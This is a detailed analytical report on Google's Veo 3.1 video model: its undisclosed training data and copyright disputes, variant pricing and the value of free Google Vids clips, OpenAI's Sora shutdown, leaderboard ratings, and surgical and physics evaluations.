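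Google trained Veo on its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units, using its JAX and ML Pathways software. The model card does not list the number of chips, training time or energy use.

Google leaves out more about Veo than it discloses. It doesn't name any sources for the training data or say how many clips or hours it used, how large the model is, or how many denoising steps it takes. Open developers disclose much more. Kandinsky 6.0 Video comes in versions with 3 billion and 29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. MOVA has 32 billion, of which it uses 18 billion at a time. *HunyuanVideo* even reports that the training data for its autoencoder had a four-to-one ratio of video to still images.

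The missing numbers hardly matter to most users, but the lack of a source list matters a great deal to people whose work may have been used.

### YouTube and the objections of rights holders

In June 2025, CNBC reported that Google was training Gemini and Veo 3 on YouTube videos. Google confirmed this but said it used only a subset of videos and honoured specific agreements with creators, according to Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI*. Even a subset could be enormous, since YouTube's library holds more than 20 billion videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*, which adds that creators cannot opt out.

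YouTube (2024) had publicly stated the previous September that it used uploads to improve products "across YouTube and Google", including through AI, and that creators had agreed to terms allowing this. But Thubron writes that many creators didn't know about it.

YouTube's setting for AI training covers only other companies, so creators can't use it to stop Google from training on their videos. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, creators can choose which outside companies may train on their videos, and the setting is off by default.

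The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025 into Google's use of web pages and YouTube videos for AI. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, the Commission is concerned that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train on them without payment, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on those videos.

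Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation" in a highly competitive market, according to *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (Chan, 2025). The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its annual global revenue and has no deadline for a decision. Despite the article's headline, the Commission had only opened an investigation and had not found that Google broke the law.

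Disney's lawyers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter on 10 December 2025, accusing it of infringing copyright by training its models on Disney's works without payment and spreading the results through its own products. Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) notes that the letter mentioned Workspace applications, the suite that includes Vids. Disney also wanted Google to identify which works it had trained on, according to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*.

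HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist* reports that Google took down the AI videos Disney had flagged, some of them made with Veo 3. Google told Axios that it trains on "public data from the open web" and offers controls such as Google-Extended for websites and Content ID for YouTube. That is a partial answer at best, because Content ID finds copies of a work on YouTube so that the owner can block or earn money from them, but doesn't show whether Google trained a model on the original.

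Google has explained its legal argument more fully in a case about music. A group of independent musicians sued over Lyria 3, the model that also composes soundtracks in Vids, and in June 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*, Google argues that the musicians accepted YouTube's terms of service when they uploaded their songs, and that those terms license YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, to reproduce the songs and make derivative works.

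A court that accepts that argument for songs would find it hard to reject for videos uploaded under the same terms. But uploaders can only license what they own, and Disney didn't agree to those terms when a fan posted a scene from one of its films. The argument also doesn't cover video that Google found elsewhere on the web.

In the same motion, Google argued that the suit rests on an "unsupported hypothesis that Google trained on their specific works". Google doesn't publish its sources, so outsiders have little chance of supporting such a hypothesis before a court orders disclosure. Disney's request for a list of works is important for that reason.

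Courts have started to let similar cases proceed. In October 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over its video models, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections. That part of the ruling offers little help against Google, which owns YouTube and doesn't need to bypass its protections.

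### Veo 3.1, Fast and Lite

Veo 3.1 comes in three versions: the full model, Fast and Lite. Google released the full model, which Flow lists as "Quality", and Fast to developers on the same day in October 2025. Google Cloud gives 17 November as the date of Fast's general release and lists Lite as still in preview. The web version of Lite's model card, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), has a publication date of 8 April 2026.

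Google hasn't explained how it made Fast and Lite cheaper to run. The usual methods are using a smaller network and running fewer denoising steps. Each step is a full pass through the network, so halving the steps roughly halves the computation.

Lite supports most of the features described in this section. According to Google, in Flow it can generate a clip from text, a first frame, a first and last frame, or reference images, and it can extend a clip. Text prompts can produce clips of four, six or eight seconds, but reference images and extensions work only at eight seconds.

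The two cheaper versions, Lite and Fast, are close in quality. Google reports that Lite's clips beat Fast's 54.6 per cent of the time on 1,000 text prompts and 47.2 per cent on 646 prompts with an image. If each prompt counts as one independent vote, two equally good models would usually each win between 47 and 53 per cent of the text comparisons and between 46 and 54 per cent of the image comparisons. So Lite probably has a slight edge with text, and the image result is consistent with equal quality. Google doesn't explain in the card how it counted ties, and the card includes no quality comparison with the full Veo 3.1.

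In April, Google promised free Vids users "Veo 3.1", and the button in the editor had the same name. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions a variant, so it is unclear which one free users got.

The best clue is in the Lite card, which lists Google Workspace as one of five places that offer the model. This most likely refers to Vids, the Workspace app for making video. The dates fit too, since the card came out within a week of the free offer. Google also chose a lighter model for free users in September, when it moved them to Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite.

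Still, "Google Workspace" could refer only to business customers, or to a feature other than the free clips. Paying Vids users had been using Veo 3.1 since November, months before the Lite card appeared, and Google may have opened the same model to everyone. It could also have switched versions between April and September without changing the name on the button.

No public document confirms which version of Veo 3.1 free users had in Google Vids. Lite is a reasonable guess, and if it is correct, tests of the full Veo 3.1 may overstate the quality of the clips those users made.

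## What the free clips are worth and why Google might give them away

In April, a free account could make 80 seconds of video a month. At Google's per-second prices for developers, that much video would have cost $32 with the full Veo 3.1 or $4 with Lite, the cheapest variant. Google never confirmed which variant free users had, so this range can't be narrowed.

### Google's prices per second

On 26 March 2026, a week before the free offer, Google charged developers $0.40 per second for Veo 3.1 video with sound, at either 720p or 1080p, and $0.15 per second for Veo 3.1 Fast. By August, Google had added a Lite version at $0.05 for 720p and cut Fast to $0.10, while the full model still cost $0.40. Google probably made both changes in early April, within days of the free offer.

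Google charges for Gemini Omni by the token, a small unit of output, and counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video. In August that came to about $0.10 a second. TechRepublic gave the same price for Omni 1.1 Flash, released on 27 August, and $0.03 for rough drafts at 360p.

On 5 November, Nangia announced that Omni 1.2 Flash would cost 30 per cent less. HelenTech (2026), a Japanese technology site, put the new price at $0.07 a second for 720p video. The software directory TrustList, which took its figures from Google's pages, also lists prices for upscaled video. It reports that since 3 December Google has sent requests for Omni 1.1 Flash to Omni 1.2 Flash and charged the newer model's price.

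| Model | Date of price (2026) | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | March and August | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | March | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.35 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | August | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | August | $0.05 | $0.08 | Not offered |
| Omni 1.1 Flash | August | $0.10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | November | $0.07 | $0.104 | $0.209 |

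Google gave developers no free allowance for any of these models. A hobbyist calling Veo from a script paid for every second of video, but could make ten clips in Vids for free.

### The value of a month's clips

Multiplying the allowance by the price per second gives these monthly values for a free account.

| Allowance | Model and price used | Price per second | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, 80 seconds | Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $32.00 |
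| April, 80 seconds | Veo 3.1 Fast, March price | $0.15 | $12.00 |
| April, 80 seconds | Veo 3.1 Fast, August price | $0.10 | $8.00 |
| April, 80 seconds | Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $4.00 |
| Late November, 60 seconds | Omni 1.2 Flash at 720p | $0.07 | $4.20 |
| Late November, 60 seconds | Omni 1.2 Flash at 1080p | $0.104 | $6.24 |

The 4K price would raise the April figure to $48, but the free clips were 720p, so it doesn't apply.

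If free users had Lite in April, as seems most likely, the offer has held its value despite the shorter allowance. If they had the full model, the offer has lost about 87 per cent of its value, assuming the November clips are 720p. Based on GadgetBond's figure of three 15-second clips, the early November allowance was worth $3.15 at 720p.

The clips that free users made in between, with Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite, are harder to value. Sixty seconds would cost $6 at the 720p price of Omni 1.1 Flash. Flash-Lite should be cheaper because it is a lighter model, but the clips were 1080p, which should cost more than 720p.

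The free clips can also be valued by what Google charges subscribers. Dividing the April prices that PPC Land reported by each plan's clip limit gives €0.44 a clip on AI Pro, or €4.40 for ten, and €2.75 for ten on AI Ultra, even when the plan's whole price is counted toward clips. Both ten-clip figures are much closer to the Lite value than to $32, and they are the better guide for someone deciding whether to pay for more clips in Vids.

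These calculations treat every clip as usable. At developer prices, someone who kept three of the ten clips would have spent $1.33 per usable clip with Lite and $10.67 with the full model. Few people making a birthday card would have paid those prices, so for many users the clips were worth less than any figure in the table.

### Why a price is not a cost

Google can change its prices without changing the model. According to PPC Land, Veo 3 Fast cost developers $0.40 a second when it came out in July 2025. Google listed the same model at $0.15 in March 2026 and $0.10 by August. The prices don't show whether the model became cheaper to run or Google accepted a smaller profit to compete.

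Google's text models show how loosely price and cost can be connected. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's standard price is $7.50 for a million tokens of output. Customers who can wait pay $3.75, and customers who want priority pay $13.50. The model and the output are the same in each case. The price depends on how much freedom Google has to run the job when its chips would otherwise be idle. Google doesn't list such discounts for Veo, but the same reasoning applies to free clips, because a person making a party invitation can wait a minute longer than a company whose own customers are waiting.

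Google's charge for higher resolution also varies by model. A 1080p frame has more than twice as many pixels as a 720p frame, but developers pay no more for 1080p with the full Veo 3.1, 20 per cent more with Fast and 60 per cent more with Lite. Computing costs can't explain these differences unless the models produce the extra pixels in different ways. More likely, Google sets prices partly by what each group of customers will pay.

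Google loses a sale only when a free user would otherwise have bought the clip. Its actual expense is the chips, electricity and staff needed to generate the clips, plus whatever else those chips could have earned. Those lost earnings could be the largest part when there are enough paying customers to keep all the chips busy.

The total also depends on how many people use the offer and how much of it they use:

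monthly cost = number of users × average seconds each × cost per second

Google hasn't disclosed any of the three for free accounts. Vids had more than a million monthly users before Google offered the free clips. If a million people each used all 80 seconds, Google would generate 80 million seconds a month, worth $4 million at Lite's price and $32 million at the full model's. If they each used two clips, the totals would be $800,000 and $6.4 million. Most people who try a free tool don't use their full allowance every month, so the lower figures are more realistic for a million users. But the offer is open to every Google account, so it could attract far more users.

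### Computing time and energy

Google's prices don't show how much computing or electricity a Veo clip takes. Google does give one relative measurement for a different model. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* compares how much video Google's systems can process at 360p and at 720p, and reports that 360p drafts are up to 60 per cent faster, at a third of the price.

A 360p frame has a quarter of the pixels of a 720p frame. If "60 per cent faster" means 60 per cent less time, a 360p draft still takes two-fifths as long, rather than a quarter. "Up to" means this is the best case, and Google doesn't give the number of chips, the length of the clips or the energy used. The figure can help a developer choose a resolution, but it isn't a measurement of Veo and can't be used to work out what a clip costs.

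Waiting time is a poor guide to how much electricity a clip uses. WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog, lists 60 to 90 seconds per clip among the claims about Omni that Google hasn't confirmed. Even if that figure is accurate, a minute on one chip uses much less electricity than a minute on 16, and part of the wait may be spent in a queue.

Length seems to be a real constraint for Google. It launched Omni with a ten-second maximum, although the model could already make longer clips. Google described the limit as a choice that would make the tool easier to offer to a broad public, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Google later switched to counting the free allowance in seconds, which also suggests that length is a constraint.

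### The end of Sora

OpenAI gave up a similar product just before Google's free offer. On 24 March 2026, it announced that it was "saying goodbye" to Sora, a social media app for sharing clips made with its video model of the same name, and promised a timetable later. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recounts that the app became hugely popular in the autumn of 2025 and alarmed Hollywood.

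OpenAI's announcement that it was shutting down Sora gave no reason, but a spokesperson gave a partial one in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI was ending both the app and the API "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the research team would keep working on simulating the world to improve robots. OpenAI thus pointed to competition for its chips, but it didn't say that Sora lost money or how much it cost to run.

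Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that, besides closing the Sora app, OpenAI had dropped its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT and would wind down a $1 billion deal with Disney. The app was due to close on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to thehuman2ai's *OpenAI shuts down Sora* (2026).

Interest in the app had already fallen. Downloads went from a peak of more than three million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million by February, according to data from the app-tracking company Appfigures cited by IBTimes UK (2026). Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) notes that Sora had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States by January. It also cites reports that attribute the closure largely to the cost of computing for consumers and developers.

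The most dramatic cost estimate, $15 million a day to run the model, is hard to believe. It comes from Thehuman2ai, which also gives figures of about $2.1 million in revenue over the product's whole life and about $1.30 in costs for each ten-second clip. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. The same article puts the peak at around a million active users, who would each have had to make 11 or 12 clips every day. After the number of users fell below 500,000, each would have had to make at least 23.

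The article's other numbers are inconsistent too. It describes the fall from a million users to under 500,000 as a drop of about 75 per cent, but those figures give a little over 50 per cent. The losses could still have been heavy. At $1.30 a clip, 500,000 people making two clips a day would cost $1.3 million daily, a large sum for a product with so little revenue. But $15 million a day could describe a short peak at most, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these figures.

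The unconfirmed per-clip estimate for Sora comes to $0.13 a second, more than Google charged developers for Fast in August and more than twice what it charged for Lite. If Google's costs were that high, it would have been selling both models at a loss, and a fully used free allowance would have cost it $10.40 a month. But Google runs different models on chips it designed, so its costs could be much lower than the Sora estimate.

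### What happened to free Sora clips elsewhere

OpenAI's decision also threatened a rival free offer from Microsoft, which let people make Sora videos through Bing. Bing's video tools relied entirely on OpenAI's models at the time. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app* (2026), the clips were around five seconds long, with daily limits that users could raise through Microsoft's rewards programme.

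Daily and monthly limits suit different users. Someone who made one five-second clip in Bing every day had 150 seconds of video after a month, almost twice what Vids offered in April. Someone who needed six clips for a video that evening might have been better off with Vids, where the whole month's allowance was available at once and each clip was three seconds longer.

Vids also competes with Google's other free video tools. YouTube's apps offer free Omni clips, and Oberoi reported in November that free users would get some access to Omni 1.2 Flash in Flow. Someone who runs out of clips in Vids may therefore be able to try those instead.

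### Why Google might give clips away

Google points people who want more clips towards a paid plan, but has otherwise said little about what it gains from the free ones. Any other explanation is an inference, either by commentators or from the design of the offer.

Selling subscriptions is the explanation closest to Google's own words. Ten clips let users learn what the model does but are too few for regular use. If free users had Lite, one new AI Pro subscription at €21.99 would cover the developer price of at least five fully used free allowances, before the cost of serving that subscriber. If they had the full model, it wouldn't cover even one, so Google would need a large share of its free users to pay, or costs far below its prices.

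The cheaper AI Plus plan fits this explanation badly. Its subscribers have never had more video in Vids than people who pay nothing, so a free user who runs out of clips has no reason to upgrade to it for more. A company using free video mainly to sell subscriptions would usually include extra video in every paid plan, though Google may want free users to go straight to AI Pro.

A desire to attract more Vids users would explain more of the April release. Someone who wants a free clip has to open the editor to make it, and may come back for the captions and teleprompter, which cost Google far less to provide than generated video. The free screen recorder also brings people into the editor. PPC Land saw it as a challenge to Loom, a popular screen-recording tool, and a way to attract people who make tutorials.

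The free clips could also help Google sell Workspace. People who learn Vids at home may use it or ask for it at work, and employers pay for Workspace by the user. Many office products spread this way. But Google hasn't published figures on how many personal users of Vids bring in business customers, so it is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter.

PPC Land also noted the new button for publishing to YouTube, which keeps users within Google's products. YouTube earns money from advertising, so it benefits from having more videos. But one person's 80 seconds of generated video a month adds little, and YouTube's own apps already had Veo. The button probably matters more for people who upload their own footage and screen recordings. The benefit to YouTube is therefore a better explanation for the button than for the free clips.

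Given its timing, the offer could have been a bid for Sora's users. Google announced it nine days after OpenAI's post, when the Sora app had more than three weeks left. Anyone looking for a replacement could have used Google's ten free clips.

Nine days is very little time to plan a release that included a music model, new avatars, a browser extension and a link to YouTube. Google had also been opening paid AI features in Vids to free accounts since the previous November, when Sora downloads were at their peak. PPC Land's report on the release named Meta, Amazon, Midjourney and Snapchat as competitors and didn't mention Sora. Google could have brought the date forward or raised the number of clips when it heard the news, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

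Free users might also be valuable to Google because prompts from ordinary people, and the clips they keep or abandon, would be useful for training a video model. Google uses content from free customers of its developer service to improve its products, and doesn't use content from paying ones. But that service includes no free video, and its rule doesn't establish what Google does with clips made in Vids.

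## How viewers and experts rate Veo's clips

Veo 3.1 did well with viewers at first, leading a large public leaderboard in December 2025 and again in March 2026, four weeks before the free offer. Newer models then overtook it, and by December 2026 it was 15th, well behind the Gemini Omni model that free Vids users now have. Surgeons who studied clips from its predecessor, Veo 3, thought the clips looked convincing but showed the surgery incorrectly.

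### How votes become a rating

Arena, a voting website known as LMArena until early 2026, runs preference tests with the public. According to Arena, a visitor enters a prompt or uploads an image, watches clips from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face weaker opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo system for ranking chess players. It gives each model one number, its rating, and finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a viewer prefers model A's clip to model B's is:

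P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

On 1 December 2026, Arena (2026) rated Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash at 1,541 and Veo 3.1 at 1,364. This 177-point difference means viewers should prefer Omni's clip about 73 per cent of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−177/400)) ≈ 0.73.

A model with a 25-point lead is expected to win about 54 per cent of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 per cent. These predictions depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating doesn't change them. Ratings from different websites therefore can't be compared directly.

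A rating also doesn't show whether a clip is good enough to use. Voters have to choose between two clips even if both are poor, while someone in Vids who generates one poor clip of a birthday party may throw it away. A single number hides differences between tasks, so a model that is excellent at dialogue and bad at sport may get the same rating as one that is decent at both.

### Google's own comparisons

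Google tested Veo 3.1 against rivals in October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Re-designed for greater realism*, the product page for Veo, reports that it came first on these measures:

| Task | Examples | Length of clips | Measures on which Veo led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from text | 1,003 | Not stated | Overall preference, following the prompt, visual quality |
| Video from an image and text | 355 | Not stated | Overall preference, following the prompt, visual quality |
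| Video with sound | 527 | Not stated | Overall preference, match between sound and picture |
| Ingredients to Video | 364 | Veo 8 seconds, others 10 | Overall preference, visual quality |
| Extending a clip | 80 | Veo 8 seconds, others 6 | Overall preference, following the prompt, visual quality |
| First and last frame supplied | 106 | Veo 8 seconds, others 10 | Overall preference, following the prompt, visual quality |
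| Inserting an object | 124 | Veo 6 seconds, others 5 | Overall preference, visual quality |

Google also reported that Veo led in realistic physics on some of the text prompts. It doesn't give the margins, the number of participants or how it recruited them in its written account. The only rival it names there is OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, which it left out of the image test because Sora didn't support realistic images of people.

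The first three tests are the most credible because they use public prompt sets. The text prompts come from MovieGenBench, which Meta released, so Google couldn't write prompts to suit Veo, and other researchers could repeat the test. For the last four, Google used its own examples, and some of those sets are small. With one vote on each of the 80 extension examples, a model as good as its rival could easily win between 39 and 61 per cent of the votes by chance.

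Google also chose which rival models to test, which settings to use and which results to publish. It lists following the prompt among Veo's wins for extending a clip, but not for Ingredients to Video, so either Google didn't ask about it there or Veo didn't win. A comparison run by Google can show that Veo was competitive in October 2025, but not that it was the best model available.

Google tested Ingredients to Video, extension and supplied frames at 720p, the same resolution as Vids. But the tests came before the January 2026 update, and free users may have had the cheaper Lite version.

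In *Our best avatars in Google Vids yet, now powered by Veo 3.1* (2025), Google Workspace claimed that people in evaluations preferred Vids avatars five times more often than avatars on other platforms. Free users couldn't use Vids avatars in April.

If every voter picked a side, a five-to-one preference for Vids means it won 83 per cent of the votes. That equals a gap of 280 rating points, compared with 177 between Omni 1.2 Flash and Veo 3.1. But the ratio would also be five to one if 50 per cent of people preferred Vids, 10 per cent preferred the rival and 40 per cent had no preference.

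Google Workspace doesn't name the other platforms or say who the raters were, what the avatars said or how many comparisons they made. The claim might be true, especially if the rivals were weak, but without a description of the method it is advertising, and a prospective user can learn very little from it.

### From first place to fifteenth

Arena added Veo 3.1 on 20 October 2025, five days after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Blockchain.News reported a post by Demis Hassabis saying that the model had entered at the top, 30 points above Veo 3 for text prompts and 70 points above for image prompts. By the formula, viewers would prefer Veo 3.1 over Veo 3 54 per cent of the time with text and 60 per cent with images. The improvement was therefore easier to see when people animated a photo, which free users could also do.

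On 1 December, LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) ranked Google models first, second and third, with ratings of 1,386, 1,375 and 1,364. *Text to Video Models* (2025), by the AI model vendor SiliconFlow, lists them as Veo 3.1 Fast, Veo 3.1 and the older Veo 3 Fast. OpenAI's best model was fourth, 24 points behind the leader. The margins of error were 12 to 18 points, so the top four were nearly tied.

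Little had changed by 6 March 2026, when Google models held the top three places on Arena. CodeSOTA (2026) ranks the 1080p version of Veo 3.1 with sound first, with a score of 1,381, and Sora 2 Pro fourth, with 1,367. The top-ranked version wasn't exactly the one Google gave away, since free Vids users got 720p clips.

Veo lost the lead at about the time it became free. HappyHorse-1.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared on the leaderboards in early April. Later that month, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported Arena scores of 1,444 for HappyHorse-1.0 and 1,460 for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Both scores were preliminary, which means the models still needed more votes after their public release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). ByteDance kept its lead, with an Arena score of 1,457 on 12 May after 22,185 votes.

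Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs similar comparisons. Its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked Veo 3.1 fourth in about May or June. Its *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, which ranks models that animate an image, placed it 13th in about October. The last column of this table applies the formula to the gap between Veo and the leader.

| Date | Leaderboard | Leader and rating | Veo 3.1's place and rating | How often viewers would prefer the leader |
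|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | LMArena, text prompts | Veo 3.1 Fast, 1,386 | 1st | – |
| 6 March 2026 | Arena, text prompts | Veo 3.1, 1,381 | 1st | – |
| 12 May 2026 | Arena, text prompts | ByteDance model, 1,457 | 3rd, 1,372 (Google's best model, almost certainly Veo 3.1) | 62% |
| About May or June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, text prompts with sound | Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, both 1,211 | 4th, 1,094 | 66% |
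| About October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, image prompts with sound | MiniMax H3, 1,140 | 13th, 1,028 | 66% |
| 1 December 2026 | Arena, text prompts | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,541 | 15th, 1,364 | 73% |

Between the two Decembers, the top rating on Arena rose by 155 points, while the best Veo rating fell by only 22. Veo slipped in the rankings mainly because better models arrived. Sora 2 Pro, Veo's closest rival at release, was just ahead of it in 14th place, with a rating of 1,368.

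Google's own newer models account for part of the fall. On 1 December 2026, three versions of Gemini Omni held the top three places on Arena, followed by Kling 4.0 at 1,505 and xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 at 1,487. On Artificial Analysis's October image board, Omni 1.1 Flash was fourth at 1,132, eight points behind the leader and 104 ahead of Veo. Free Vids users can now generate fewer seconds of video a month than in April, but viewers would usually prefer the clips they can make now.

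Arena's voters were probably comparing Omni and Veo clips of different lengths. Arena lists median costs of $0.70 for an Omni 1.2 clip and $3.20 for a Veo clip, enough at Google's developer prices for ten seconds of Omni and eight of Veo. The extra length may have helped Omni, although two more seconds also leave more time for a visible mistake.

The voters have changed as well. When LMArena ran video tests on the chat service Discord, other members could vote on a clip, not just the person who requested it. The site counted only votes cast before it revealed the models' names. On its new website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, as Arena explained in March 2026. For its ratings of clips with sound, Artificial Analysis now relies on evaluators it has vetted. Veo fell behind on both sites, so how either one recruits voters is unlikely to explain the drop.

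### The cheaper versions come close

Some of the best evidence on how the versions of Veo 3.1 compare also comes from Artificial Analysis, which rated the full model at 1,094, Fast at 1,089 and Lite at 1,075. Those ratings imply that viewers would prefer the full model to Lite only about 53 per cent of the time, even though developers paid eight times as much for it at 720p. If free users had Lite, as seems likely, the full model's ratings only slightly overstate the quality of their text-prompted clips.

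In its own test, Google reported that Lite had a 54.6 per cent win rate against Fast on text prompts, which is equivalent to a lead of about 32 points. Artificial Analysis had Lite 14 points behind Fast. Different prompts and raters could explain the difference.

Sound seems to help Veo, which ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis among models with sound but outside the top five on the leaderboard for silent video. A Vids user who mutes a clip and adds music may therefore lose some of what viewers liked.

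### A smaller test without sound

Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, ran a more controlled comparison that included Veo 3.1 Fast. They chose 50 demanding prompts that people had written for video models and had a language model expand them. Six models each made one clip per prompt, 300 in all. They generated the Veo clips in March 2026, shortly before Google's free offer.

Each prompt gave 15 pairs of models, or 750 in all. Seven people cast 2,696 votes on clips labeled only "Video A" and "Video B". They had to watch for at least ten seconds before voting and couldn't declare a tie. This table shows the ratings, with the formula applied to Veo's lead over each of the other models.

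| Model | Rating | 95% interval | How often viewers would prefer Veo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,614 | 1,595–1,635 | – |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1,572 | 1,552–1,592 | 56% |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1,518 | 1,500–1,538 | 63% |
| LTX-2 | 1,479 | 1,460–1,500 | 69% |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1,462 | 1,443–1,482 | 71% |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1,355 | 1,333–1,376 | 82% |

Veo came first even though the study didn't test sound, one of Veo's main strengths. On Artificial Analysis, where voters could hear the clips, Veo 3.1 Fast led a January version of Kling 2.6 Pro by 107 points, compared with 42 in the study.

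Veo's clips ran for about eight seconds, while all the others ran for about five. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that hiding the models' names made it infeasible to favour a particular model. But an annotator who noticed that some clips were always longer could have recognised Veo's clips without a label. Longer clips may also seem more impressive because more can happen in them.

Three of the seven annotators judged all 750 pairs and cast 83 per cent of the votes. One of the three was a co-author. On average, two annotators chose the same clip only 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had guessed. When the co-author later judged all the pairs again, they made the same choice 90 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore a matter of taste, so seven other people might have ranked the closest models differently.

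The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because they show only how the ratings would vary with different votes on the same clips. Inbasekar and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model score the clips, and checked how its ratings changed with different selections from the 50 prompts. Gemini ranked the six models in the same order, but the intervals for its ratings were about three times as wide, and Veo's overlapped with Kling's. The study is good evidence that Veo 3.1 Fast was better than the four lower-ranked models and weaker evidence that it beat Kling.

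The test result is also consistent with Veo's lower place on the public leaderboards that spring, because the test didn't include Seedance 2.0 or HappyHorse-1.0, and Kling had already released version 3.0.

### What surgeons noticed

Ordinary voters can judge whether a clip looks good, but they may miss mistakes an expert would see. For *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues asked four surgeons to assess clips from Veo 3. The researchers took 50 moments from recordings of three hysterectomies and three operations on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. They gave Veo a single frame from each moment and had it generate the next eight seconds.

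Two surgeons from the relevant specialty scored each clip after watching what really happened next. They used a scale from 1, very poor, to 5, indistinguishable from reality, and judged four levels of plausibility:

- **Appearance:** whether the lighting, texture and movement look real.
- **Instruments:** whether the tools move and work as a surgeon would use them.
- **Tissue response:** whether organs stretch, tear or bleed as they should.
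- **Intent:** whether the actions make sense at that stage of the operation.

The surgeons gave separate scores for the clip at one, three and eight seconds. These are the average scores at one and eight seconds, using prompts that named the operation but not its stage:

| Level | Hysterectomy, 1 second | Hysterectomy, 8 seconds | Pituitary surgery, 1 second | Pituitary surgery, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
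| Appearance | 3.72 | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.41 |
| Instruments | 3.36 | 1.78 | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Tissue response | 3.06 | 1.64 | 2.84 | 1.78 |
| Intent | 3.11 | 1.61 | 2.03 | 1.13 |

The clips continued to look realistic even as the surgery in them became implausible. In one, a suction tool dragged away a whole block of surgical foam as if it were a solid object, when it should have drawn loose fluid from the surface. In another, Veo generated an instrument that doesn't exist. Visual distortions made up only 6.2 per cent of the errors the surgeons found in the hysterectomy clips and 2.8 per cent in the pituitary clips.

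Naming the stage of the operation in Veo's prompt made no consistent difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model lacks surgical knowledge, not just context. The results fit that conclusion, although a longer prompt describing each movement might have worked better.

The test was harsh in some ways. One of the listed errors was an instrument moving right when the real one had moved left, though a single frame doesn't determine what a surgeon will do next. The surgeons knew which footage was generated and didn't score any real clips blind, so it's unclear how close to 5 real surgery would have come. Scores fell between one and eight seconds partly because each clip starts from a real frame and has had little time to go wrong after one second.

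Despite those weaknesses, an invented instrument or foam that behaves like a brick is still an error. Veo 3.1 may do better than Veo 3, but the surgeons didn't test it.

Google promotes Vids for training videos. A generated clip of a technician welcoming new staff can work well. If the clip shows the technician repairing a pump, someone who knows the job needs to check it, because a new employee may not notice if the repair is wrong.

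## How Veo does on tests of physics and reasoning

Some generated clips can be checked against a known correct result. If a video opens with an apple in mid-air half a metre above a kitchen counter, gravity determines where the apple should be a fifth of a second later, and software can measure how far the generated apple is from that point. Preference tests record only which clips viewers like, so a model can win votes with an apple that falls too slowly.

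Researchers have tested Veo on falling objects, mazes, board games and everyday tasks such as packing a bag. Veo 3.1 usually ranked in the middle or lower among the models compared, and it rarely completed a task without a mistake. It ranked first overall in only one comparison.

### Objects that fall, bounce and collide

Jain and Wu (2026), in *RigidBench*, took their right answers from a physics simulator. They placed everyday objects such as lemons, tennis balls and drinks cans in photorealistic scenes and had the simulator work out how the objects move. The test set has 100 examples, 20 for each of these tasks:

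- an object falls 50 to 70 centimetres
- a bouncy object falls from the same height
- two objects roll down facing ramps and collide
- an object rolls down a ramp into a row of three others
- an object falls onto a cluster of three others

Jain and Wu gave eight models the first frame and a short description of the motion, and had each one generate what happens next. They also asked every model for a fixed camera, normal speed and realistic physics. They scored about the first two seconds of each clip.

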